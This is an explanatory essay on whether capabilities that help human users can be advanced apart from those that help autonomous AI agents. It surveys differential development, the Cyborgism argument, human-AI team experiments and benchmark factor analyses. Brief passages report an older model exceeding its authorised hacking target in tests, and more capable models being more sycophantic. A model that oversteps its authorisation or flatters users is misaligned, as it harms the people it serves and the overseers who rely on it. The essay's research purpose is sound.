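# AI capabilities that mainly help human users and capabilities that mainly help autonomous agents

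## The two groups of capabilities and the question about them

People use AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad ways. Often a person reads what the model writes and decides what to do next. Increasingly, a person gives the model a goal and lets it work alone for hours. Explaining a subject clearly seems to matter mostly in the first case, and recovering from mistakes mostly in the second, where nobody else is there to catch them. Some people who worry about AI systems acting on their own have therefore asked whether research could improve the abilities that help a reader without also improving those that help a model work alone.

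In a chat, a doctor might ask GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, which antibiotic is safest for a patient who takes a blood thinner. The doctor reads the answer, asks a follow-up question and writes the prescription. An engineer might give the same model a large program with failing tests in the evening and go home while the model works on it until the next day. Runs of that length do happen. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a 30-hour effort that put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check.

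The doctor needs the model to have medical knowledge, answer clearly, say honestly how sure it is, and perhaps ask about the patient's kidneys. The coding run depends on the model knowing how to program and keeping to the goal. The model must also notice that its last repair broke something else, and undo that repair. Both tasks require the model to read a request correctly and reason well about it, which makes the two groups of capabilities hard to separate.

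### Terms

A model assists when a person reads its output and makes the decisions as the work proceeds. It operates autonomously when it takes many steps towards a goal without a person making decisions between steps. These terms describe how people use a model, and most models can work either way.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) divides the range between assistance and autonomous operation more finely, into five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It illustrates the roles with a request for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An operator plans the research and gets search queries and code completions from the agent. A collaborator edits the agent's draft plan and splits the tasks with it. A consultant only comments while the agent plans and does the work. The user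 is an operator or collaborator in assistance and an observer in fully autonomous operation. The consultant and approver roles mix the two.

Feng and colleagues also argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A developer can require a highly capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a program whose only tool is a calculator run unsupervised. Research on a model's abilities therefore changes how well the model would do if somebody let it run alone, but does not by itself make the model autonomous.

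Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do by default. A model may be able to ask a useful question about an unclear instruction and still guess nearly every time. One can also rise while the other falls. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a test that gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. Yet Astra was the better hacker, with a 42.4% success rate on the ExploitGym benchmark against Sol's 30.3%.

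### How one model comes to serve both uses

Developers first train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. In this stage, called pretraining, it learns about both medicine and programming. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In conversations, the score may reflect whether a reply is accurate and suits the person who asked, and in long tasks it may reflect whether the finished program passes its tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn through reinforcement learning to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Recognising mistakes helps a model both give a doctor a better answer and get further through a night of coding.

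Training a model on conversations can affect its behavior well beyond conversation. According to the commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.5 Instant health parity and new RL-based beneficial traits research*, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations to strengthen traits such as truthfulness and humility under uncertainty. The model improved on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, including some on deception and gaming the score on a task. But most of these evaluations test what the model tends to do, so they don't show whether it can do more on its own than before.

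"The same model" needs some qualification, since companies sell families of models. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic advises customers to start with the quick Sonnet 5.5 for replies that a person is waiting for, and to move up to the larger Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects. That division follows speed, cost and difficulty, rather than giving the doctor and the engineer models with different talents. Medicine doesn't seem to need a special model either. The Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* reports a study in *Nature Medicine* in which general models such as Claude and Gemini did better than dedicated medical tools.

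Single products now also combine the two uses. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product for clinicians that ran on GPT-5 models (Axios, *ChatGPT unveils new health tool for doctors*, 2026). By November, OpenAI was offering improved clinical answers in the product, along with computer-use agents, which operate other software on the user's behalf (OpenAI, *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). *HLTH26* (Pennic, 2026) lists GPT-6 Astra among the models behind those agents.

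### Differential development

Advancing one group of capabilities ahead of the other is a case of differential development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in 2002 as "differential technological development". He argued that societies can rarely stop a profitable technology altogether, so they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the rest. For language models, this would mean putting money and talent into capabilities that help people think and check, and letting those that matter for unsupervised action come later.

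Sorting technologies this way is hard. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes a series of cases that well-informed people classify in opposite ways, with each side finding its answer obvious. A missile shield looks defensive, but it also gives a country more reason to strike first, because the country has less to fear from retaliation. Bostrom's own paper counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, because it might help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would say so today, and advises having independent people regularly re-evaluate any such classification. An ability such as explanation deserves the same suspicion. It looks harmless because we picture a person reading the explanation, but that doesn't tell us what else the ability makes possible.

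### The Cyborgism argument

In *Cyborgism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kees and Janus (2023) made an early and detailed case for the asymmetry. They wanted to speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, without hastening the development of dangerous autonomous agents. They wrote about GPT models that had been pretrained but not trained with reinforcement learning, and listed four things these models lacked as agents.

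Pretrained models lacked goal-directedness. They continued a document in any way their training data made likely, and nothing steered the text back towards a chosen result. They also lacked long-term coherence, partly because they could read only a limited stretch of text at a time, and partly because everything they wrote became evidence for what should come next, so one wrong answer made further wrong answers more likely. They were weakly grounded in reality and could not know today's date, for example, unless the prompt contained it. Lastly, they lacked robustness, since their output varied a great deal between attempts and small errors compounded.

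*Cyborgism* then argues that each of these weaknesses is useful to a human user. Because the model isn't pursuing a goal, its text is easy to steer, and a small change to the prompt sends it in a new direction. With no long-term memory, it can think about a problem afresh, which is hard for people stuck in a rut. It can take on any character or accept an impossible premise because it isn't tied to a particular situation in the real world. Its outputs also vary widely, which helps users who care more about the best output than the worst.

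Variance in a model's output can help a person who chooses among drafts but hurt a model that works unattended. Suppose one draft in ten is excellent. A person who asks for ten independent drafts, and can recognise a good one and discard the rest, will find at least one excellent draft about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). Now suppose a model works alone through a hundred steps, gets each one right 99% of the time, and cannot go back. It finishes without an error about 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>).

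Kees and Janus present Loom as the example to follow. It is an interface that generates many continuations of a text at once and displays them as a tree. The user provides all the direction, cutting off the branches that wander and extending the ones that look promising. Kees and Janus therefore advised researchers to build more tools like it and to leave the four gaps unfilled. Filling the gaps supplies the missing pieces of an autonomous agent. They thought it also tends to make the language model less useful to the human user, because fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback narrow the range of outputs anyone can get from it.

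*Cyborgism* acknowledges that the two groups are hard to separate. It borrows a distinction between agents, which pursue a built-in goal; genies, which carry out an order and then wait; and oracles, which only answer questions. A good oracle needs nearly the same four capabilities as an agent, even though it seems purely assistive. It must try to answer the question, whereas a pretrained model only continues the text. It must also keep a chain of subquestions coherent, know the present state of the world, and not be wrong all the time. The post concludes that an oracle looks much like an agent in a box with a narrow channel to the outside, and that research on oracles is about as risky as research on agents.

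The same post also raises a wider version of the worry, that "usefulness and agency are not orthogonal". Some improvements make a tool more useful without making it more of an agent, such as making Wikipedia more accurate. But improving a missile's shape and aim helps it hit its target only up to a point, because the wind is unpredictable, and the obvious next improvement is an onboard computer that steers. People who direct a model by hand also leave a record of how they did it, and a developer will be tempted to train the next model on that record.

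This difficulty weakens the asymmetry more than its place late in the post suggests. Like the doctor with a question about antibiotics, most people who consult a chatbot want an oracle, and hardly any want to prune a tree of divergent text. The strengths that Kees and Janus describe belong to an unusual kind of assistance, in which a skilled operator has what the model lacks, and they grant that the evidence for its benefits is largely anecdotal. For the ordinary kind, their analysis implies that assistance and autonomous operation will improve together.

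Developers have since worked on all four gaps. For coherence, OpenAI lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a session when it becomes too long for the model to read at once. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written by early testers, reports that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, in a single thread. For goal-directedness, OpenAI says Astra is less likely than earlier models to mistake a user's passing remark for a new goal and drop the original one. Web browsing and computer use connect the model to the present state of the world. For robustness, OpenAI measured how often models withstood malicious instructions planted in material they were reading, and the rate rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. Developers did not follow the advice to leave the gaps alone, but later proposals to advance some capabilities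 before others are based on the same hope.

### Eight candidates

The abilities at issue today are all ones that a developer adds to a model, unlike those on the 2023 list. Kees and Janus hoped then that people could benefit from what models lacked.

| Seems to serve | Capability | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Explanation | Putting what the model knows into a form that a particular reader can understand and use |
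| Assistance | Calibrated uncertainty | Stating confidence that matches how often the model is right, so that claims made at 70% hold up seven times in ten |
| Assistance | Clarifying questions | Noticing that a request is unclear and asking for the information that would change the result |
| Assistance | Legible reasoning | Setting out working that a human reader can follow and check |
| Autonomous operation | Persistence | Continuing with a task over many steps without stopping early or drifting from it |
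| Autonomous operation | Self-monitoring | Keeping track of progress and noticing when something has gone wrong |
| Autonomous operation | Error recovery | Finding a way forward after a mistake or a failed step |
| Autonomous operation | Unsupervised goal pursuit | Choosing and carrying out the next steps towards a goal with nobody deciding between them |

The left-hand column records first impressions, and some already look doubtful. Developers do treat the assistance abilities as targets in their own right. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), for example, lists asking for relevant context and explaining uncertainty among a model's gains on health questions. But models also ask clarifying questions during autonomous work. OpenAI says that in its coding tool, Codex, Astra can ask the user a question and continue with whatever does not depend on the reply. If the user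 does not reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where it can and waits when the decision is consequential.

### Two readings of "autonomy lags"

The claim that autonomy lags behind assistance can be causal or historical. The causal claim is that work on explanation, calibration, clarifying questions or legible reasoning improves what a person can do with a model's help more than it improves what the model can do alone. An ideal test would improve one ability, hold everything else fixed and measure both results. The historical claim is that, over some period, models got better at assisting people faster than they got better at working alone.

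Either claim can be true without the other. If companies spend heavily on training for long tasks, autonomous operation may move far ahead even though work on calibration contributes nothing to it. The opposite case is more likely to mislead a funder. Autonomy may trail for years because nobody has yet trained for it directly, while every improvement in answering questions makes it easier to develop, much as the oracle argument implies. A funder who looked only at the record would think the gap was safe and fund question-answering work that helps close it.

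Launch tables can encourage this confusion. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's reported score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line, rose from 37.3% to 57.9%. The score on HealthBench Professional, which uses clinicians' questions, rose from 60.5% to 63.4%. The first gain is about seven times the second, but that doesn't mean autonomy advanced seven times as far, because a point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on the other. HealthBench Professional also grades the model's replies, not how well a doctor does with them. Later that month, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results in the system card after finding that an evaluation had been misconfigured. Even a sound comparison could help test only the historical claim, because OpenAI changed many things between the two models and a before-and-after table can't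 show which change raised which score.

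## How to measure whom a capability serves

Researchers can run the ideal test of the causal claim, or something close to it, as an experiment with people and models. Correlations between benchmark scores across models can't replace this experiment, because the models differ in many ways at once, as successive releases do.

### The three-way comparison

The experiment starts with a fixed set of tasks that a person and the model could attempt separately or together. For the doctor choosing an antibiotic, it might be a few hundred written cases for which specialists have already agreed on the best treatment. Researchers collect three scores: the doctors' score without the model, the model's solo score, and the assisted score of doctors who consult the model. The same graders should mark all the answers without knowing who produced them.

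Next, the researchers change one ability. For example, they might train the model further on calibrated uncertainty alone, and use other tests to check that its medical knowledge has stayed the same. Then they score the new version both by itself and when doctors use it, and compare the two gains.

The doctors who get the new version should be a different group, assigned at random. If the first group came back for a second round, their practice with the cases would look like an improvement in the model. Matching the groups on unaided scores is not enough, because doctors who do equally well alone may differ in how well they work with AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) had 667 people solve reasoning problems with and without AI, and found that solving problems alone and solving them with AI are distinct abilities.

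### The spillover ratio

The spillover ratio is the gain in solo score divided by the gain in assisted score from the same improvement. It summarizes the experiment's outcome in one number, but it isn't an established measure.

If better calibration lifts the assisted score from 60% to 70% and the solo score from 40% to 45%, the ratio of the solo gain to the assisted gain is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5. The model gains one point on its own for every two that people gain with it. When the assisted score rises, a ratio of 0 means the improvement helps only people, and a ratio above 1 means it helps autonomous operation more. A negative ratio means one score rose while the other fell.

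Autonomy can increase even when the ratio is below 1. The model in the example works better alone than it did before. A funder who worries about any rise in solo performance, and not just about the balance between the two uses, should look first at the 5-point rise.

Percentage points treat every step on the scale as equal, which becomes misleading near the ends. A score of 95% can rise by only five points, however much the model improves. Log-odds allow for this. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. A score of 60% gives odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and log-odds of 0.405.

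| | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted score | 60% (log-odds 0.405) | 70% (0.847) | 10 | 0.442 |
| Solo score | 40% (−0.405) | 45% (−0.201) | 5 | 0.205 |

The ratio in log-odds is 0.205/0.442, or about 0.46. This is close to 0.5 because all four scores lie near the middle of the scale. If the assisted score instead rises from 90% to 95% and the solo score from 40% to 47%, the ratio is 1.4 in percentage points, which seems to favour autonomous operation. In log-odds, the gains are 0.75 for assistance and 0.29 for solo work, so the ratio is 0.38 and the improvement seems to favour people. The second reading has some merit, since going from 90% to 95% halves the failures, while going from 40% to 47% removes only about 12% of them.

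Data Colada, a blog about statistics, explains the effect with the example of someone deciding whether to buy a house. A slightly better return on the investment hardly changes the chance of a purchase if the buyer already loves the house, but it can change that chance a good deal if the buyer is lukewarm. The buyer who loves the house may care just as much about money, but was already so likely to buy that the probability can't rise much.

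Using log-odds is still an assumption about scale. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) argues that a response probability is interesting only for what it reflects about some underlying quantity, and that researchers must specify how the probability maps onto that quantity before interpreting an interaction. Nobody knows the true mapping for a doctor's skill with a chatbot. If points and log-odds put the ratio on opposite sides of 1, researchers should report both and leave the question open.

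Small gains also take many attempts to detect. Researchers need about 350 independent attempts with each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 60% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the solo rise from 40% to 45% takes about 1,500 with each, but those attempts don't need a doctor.

### Why both baselines matter

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, compared assisted clinicians with both alternatives by reanalysing two studies in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI support. The data cover six settings and 8,723 reads, each one clinician's judgement of one case. Clinicians and models stated a probability *p* that a finding was present, and each answer scored 1 − (*p* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>, where *y* is 1 if the finding was present and 0 if it wasn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores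 0.75, and a perfect forecaster scores 1.

| Setting | Reads | Assisted minus clinician alone | Assisted minus model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no history | 1,980 | +0.0056 | −0.0175 |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 | −0.0143 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | +0.0185 | −0.0246 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | +0.0106 | −0.0157 |
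| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.0836 | −0.0206 |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | +0.0713 | −0.0328 |

In all six settings, assisted clinicians scored higher than clinicians alone but lower than the model alone. The two chest X-ray gains "with history" are too small to distinguish from zero, while the shortfall against the model is about two standard errors or more in every setting. Some clinicians saw the same case more than once, which may have affected their later judgements. Studies of this kind also do not reproduce hospital practice.

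Khosravi and Huo contrast these results with a coding benchmark from *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025). Forty-five programmers each did two tasks alone and two with an AI coding assistant. They solved 18.89% of tasks alone and 31.11% with the assistant, which solved 0.67% by itself.

AI helped people in both medicine and coding, so comparing assisted people only with unaided people would make the two cases look alike. Comparing assisted people with the model alone shows the difference. The programmers supplied something that the coding agent lacked, whereas the clinicians, on average, made the model's predictions worse. Both cases show what researchers call augmentation, but only coding shows synergy. According to the meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), the medical pattern is the usual one.

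Measuring both baselines for a working team takes a lot of extra work, because a person must redo each task without the model and the model must redo it without the person. Khosravi and Huo propose choosing at random which tasks to redo, with a probability that rises with the square root of *s*/(*d*<sup>2</sup>*c*). Here *s* is how hard the missing result is to predict, *d* is the estimated margin by which the team beats that baseline, and *c* is the cost of redoing the task. In simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, their rule correctly established in 77.1% of runs that the team beat both baselines, against 65.1% for a standard method that ignores *d*. When the two comparisons were about equally hard, their rule succeeded in 39.1% of runs, against 44.4% for the standard method.

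### When solo gains don't reach the user

How much a user gains from a better model depends partly on whether the user and the model make the same mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) analyzes this for methods that combine a person's answer with a model's answer. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right on 75% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they disagree on only 7.5% of cases, and a referee who always picked the right answer when they disagreed would be right on 78.75% of all cases. With a correlation of 0.4, they disagree on 22.5% of cases and the referee would be right on 86.25%. Training that fixes only the model's errors on questions doctors already answer correctly would therefore raise the model's score when it works alone but do little for the score of a doctor using it. The calculation leaves out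 conversation, in which the doctor and the model may reach an answer that neither had at the start.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) found a wide gap between how well models work alone and how much they help people. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 models or with none, and expert graders marked the work out of 7. On analytical and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52. The models' own work gained 0.51 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and the best model averaged above 6. Yet people with AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they had, because they improved weak models' drafts and made strong models' drafts worse. Riedl and Weidmann found a similar but less stark pattern. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23.

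The spillover ratio doesn't work for Merali's grades, because dividing 0.51 by a number that can't be distinguished from zero could give 50 or −50 depending on noise. In such cases, researchers should report the two gains with their margins of error and not calculate a ratio.

The result also depends on what the researchers count as success. Newer models helped participants finish faster, by about 8% for each year of model progress, but did not raise their grades. Many abilities improve together as compute grows and time passes, so the experiment measures the effect of general progress, not of explanation or calibration alone.

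### The case for testing people and models together

In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should pay much more attention to assisted scores. They argue that benchmarks steer research, so ranking models by solo performance leads developers to build replacements for people. They think current benchmarks neglect abilities such as useful explanation, expressing uncertainty and asking clarifying questions, which are three of the four candidates that seem to serve assistance. They would score the quality and speed of the joint work, what the person learned, how much mental effort the work took, and whether the person trusted the model to the right degree.

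To limit the cost of recruiting people, Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing. Cheap solo benchmarks screen for basic capability, simulated users allow quick trials of a design, and real participants test systems that are close to deployment. Kulveit and colleagues would still keep solo tests for systems that need them, such as self-driving cars.

The team evaluation that Kulveit and colleagues propose would supply assisted scores, which are now mostly missing, but those scores alone can't reveal spillover. A developer that trained its models to raise assisted scores might raise solo scores just as fast. Kulveit and colleagues expect team evaluation to produce complements to people, but that depends partly on whether the abilities it rewards have a low spillover ratio, which still needs to be measured. However, they cite work by Bansal and colleagues suggesting that the two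 scores can move in opposite directions. In that work, maximising a model's solo accuracy could make the human-AI team less effective because people found the more complex model harder to predict.

### How the measurement goes wrong

Since people are slow and expensive, many researchers have a second model play the user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, all dealing with the same agent, on 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulated customers were more polite, gave complete information early and put up with the agent's mistakes. These differences matter most for clarifying questions. If a simulated customer gives the order number in the first message, the agent has nothing to ask, and an improvement in asking will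 appear not to help users.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent with different user simulators and found that its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Even simulators that agreed with each other could mispredict how the agent would perform with real people. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with real Americans, and on tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with real ones. The simulators also predicted results less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

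Quality checks on simulators can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), researchers planted ten faults in simulated users, such as a changed goal or a readiness to approve broken work. Three existing sets of checks caught six, five and six of the faults, and their combined scores even favoured the users who approved broken work. The paper's own checks caught all ten. The surest test is still to repeat a sample of the tasks with real people and see whether the conclusion holds.

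A change in propensity can look like a change in capability. Suppose the old version of a model asked a clarifying question about one unclear request in ten, the new version does so for half of them, and the assisted score rises. The model may have become better at recognising what it needs to know, or it may only ask more often. Researchers can find out by telling both versions to ask whenever the answer would change the result. If the old version then does as well as the new one, it already had the ability. Users still benefit from the new habit, but a funder can't tell from the higher score what happens when the ability improves. Solo scores have the same problem, because a model that tends to stop and report back may fail a long task that it could have finished.

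Interfaces cause a similar confusion. Luo and colleagues ran their coding agents once with no human involvement and once with a researcher who stepped in only for procedural failures and gave no help with the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models behind the agents, passed 19% of test cases in the first condition, and the same model passed 30% in the second. A company that released a sturdier interface together with a new model could easily credit the model with such a gain. To separate the two effects, researchers should test both the old and new models in both interfaces. A poor interface can also hide what a model could do for people. Merali's participants had a text chat with limited access to tools, and AI raised their earnings by only $0.34 a minute on tasks that needed other software, compared with $1.58 on the rest. Merali warns that this set-up may understate how well current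 models do on the first kind of task.

Some studies make a team look good by comparing it with a weak baseline. In *CentaurEval*, Luo and colleagues included a type of task only if one standard model solved at most 5% of the examples and each leading model at most 10%. The programmers' large lead over the agent is therefore partly a result of how the tasks were selected. The models also date from 2025, and Luo and colleagues expect later agents to manage some of the tasks alone. Rerunning the agent's solo test with the best current model, and with the time, tools and attempts a real user would allow, shows how much of the lead remains. Weak human participants distort the comparison between the team and people working alone, since Riedl and Weidmann found that less able people gained most from AI.

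Log-odds also work poorly when solo scores are very low. The agent solved 3 of 450 tasks alone (0.67%) and 13 with procedural help. That gain is about two percentage points, but in log-odds it is larger than a rise from 50% to 80%. For a score of zero, log-odds are undefined.

Other tasks don't suit a three-way comparison. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) points out that the usual studies of AI assistance presuppose a party who can do the task alone, which excludes tasks that no single party can attempt. For example, a model can write a wedding speech with the best man, but alone it lacks his stories, however well it writes. If researchers record its solo score as zero before and after an improvement, the spillover ratio is also zero and the ability looks purely assistive. A solo score that stays at the bottom of the scale through every version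 of the model is a warning sign of this problem. The researchers can put the best man's stories in the model's instructions for the solo test, or drop the task and state that the ratio doesn't cover tasks like it.

### A quick screening question

Few funders can run the full experiment for every ability, but they can do a rough first sort by asking whether the system would still need the ability if no person read its output. A model repairing a program overnight would still need error recovery, because it must be able to undo a bad change even if the engineer never reads the record. A model would not need to find words that won't alarm a frightened patient if no one read them.

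Explanation can help agents as well as human users, because agents read one another's output. An agent that divides a job among several others has to explain each part, and an agent that checks the result needs working it can follow. Even a single agent may depend on its own explanations, as GPT-6 Astra does when it returns to notes it made earlier in a long session. For explanation and legible reasoning, it is better to ask whether the ability accommodates something particular to human readers, such as their feelings or limited patience, or provides what any reader needs, such as an accurate and well-ordered account.

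An ability that a system needs to work alone can also help human users. Catching mistakes, for example, also improves the answers of a doctor using the system. Even when the finished system doesn't need an ability to work alone, training that ability may improve its solo performance. A model that practises explaining drug interactions to patients may get better at working them out, which researchers would discover only by measuring its score without human help.

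## Whether the two groups separate in benchmark data

Benchmark scores are much easier to get than results from experiments with people. Leaderboards list hundreds of models, each with results on a dozen or more tests. If the abilities that help human users were largely unrelated to those that help agents, some models should be good at one group and poor at the other, and the scores should fall into two clusters. Researchers who analyzed the structure of such scores found one dominant dimension and hints of a smaller agentic one. They found no dimension for helping people, but their data included almost no tests of it.

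### From a table of scores to a general score

The analysis starts with a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Some benchmarks are scored as percentages and others as ratings, so the researcher first rescales every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A rescaled score of 1 then means that a model did one standard deviation better than the average model on that benchmark.

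The next step is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. If *z*<sub>ij</sub> is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, and *w*<sub>j</sub> is the weight on that benchmark, the model's overall score is *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>i1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>i2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>b</sub>*z*<sub>ib</sub>. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger spread. The set of weights that gives the largest spread is the first principal component. When models that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest, the weights are all positive and the score is close to a plain average. Researchers then read it as a general capability factor. The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible.

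The first component's share of the variance depends on how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If every pair among *b* benchmarks had the same correlation *r*, the share would be (1 + (*b* − 1)*r*)/*b*. Twelve uncorrelated benchmarks would give 1/12, or about 8%, while twelve with pairwise correlations of 0.675 would give about 70%. A dominant first component therefore shows that models good at one test are usually good at the others, but does not explain why.

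Finally, the researcher takes a measure from outside the table, such as calibration error, and checks whether it puts the models in the same order as the general score. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σ*d*<sup>2</sup>/(*n*(*n*<sup>2</sup> − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on calibration, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value near 1 means the measure mostly tracks general capability, while a value near 0 means it reflects something else or is mostly noise.

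### Preference and calibration in older models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised this procedure in *Safetywashing* to test whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They calculated their general score from 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Their 26 chat models are now old, and the strongest examples they list are Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B. The first component explained 70.8% of the variance, close to what the formula gives for the tests' average correlation of 0.675.

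The paper gives correlations as percentages and counts anything below 40% as low. For comparison, it notes that the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%.

| Measure | What it scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Replies to 80 multi-turn questions, graded by a model | 78.7% with general score |
| Chatbot Arena | People's votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% with general score |
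| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% with general score |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% with general score |
| Brier score | Squared error of stated probabilities | 95.5% with accuracy |
| Calibration error | Gap between confidence and frequency of being right | 20.1% with accuracy |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena come closest to measuring assistance, since both assess which reply a reader would prefer. The models that did better on exam questions also tended to write the preferred replies. Neither benchmark tests whether readers achieved more with those replies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model's Arena ranking may also partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

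Of the eight candidates, Ren and colleagues directly measured only calibrated uncertainty, and their two measures gave different results. The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so across models it largely measures accuracy. Calibration error mostly excludes accuracy, and the more accurate models were barely better on it. This is the clearest sign in benchmark data that an ability from the assistance group is separate from general capability. Calibration could still help autonomous agents, since an agent whose confidence matches its record could use that confidence to decide which of its steps to check, even if calibration and accuracy were unrelated across models.

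The negative figure for sycophancy means that the more capable models gave in to users more often. Sycophancy is a propensity, and many of the other benchmarks that correlate weakly or negatively with the general score also measure propensities, including a test of harmful and power-seeking behavior in text adventure games. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge correlate with capability while tests of moral tendencies do not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring. For someone sorting abilities, a low correlation is a reason to check whether the benchmark measures an ability at all.

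*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on a reasoning test often agreed as closely with rankings on a knowledge test as with rankings on another reasoning test. The data did show a difference between tests of harmful requests and tests of harmless ones. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and predicting individual answers on the two kinds of test required two separate traits.

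Their results also show how the scoring method could produce an apparent factor for assistance. Benchmarks with the same scoring format resembled each other more than benchmarks about the same concept, especially when a language model did the grading. Explanations usually need a judge, whereas programs can be graded by running tests. If explanation benchmarks clustered together and apart from coding benchmarks, the reason might only be that a model had graded them.

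### Signs of an agentic dimension

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how AI models ranked on benchmarks that it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A benchmark's subject therefore makes only a modest difference to which models do well on it.

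Both medians are probably higher than they would be among models of the same age. Some benchmarks cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, looks at what remains once the general factor is removed. That factor, the first component, explained about half the variance. The second component was only borderline when compared with components from random data, but its largest positive weights all went to agentic tasks (The Agent Company, OSUniverse, OSWorld and the Factorio Learning Environment). The largest negative weights went to two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Five Claude models scored highest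 on this component and five OpenAI models scored lowest, hence the name "Claudiness".

A model's agentic ability can thus be somewhat above or below its general level. But the tests at the other end of the component cover vision and mathematics, not explanation or clarifying questions, so the component can't show that autonomy and assistance vary separately. Epoch AI also had to fill gaps in the table by estimating each missing score from the five most similar models, and these estimates add no independent evidence about the models with missing scores.

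Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested directly whether benchmarks of practical work form a factor of their own. The data came from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, as of July 2026. Four of its twelve benchmarks imitated paid professional work or required many steps with tools. Scores on all twelve were available for 96 configurations, each of which is one model at one setting of reasoning effort.

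The first component accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, or 79.4%. The second accounted for 0.91, less than the maximum of about 1.57 for a second component from random tables of the same size. By the rule Zhu set in advance, there was only one factor, so the four work benchmarks didn't form a separate one. When Zhu adjusted for release date and forced the analysis to produce three factors, all four work benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one.

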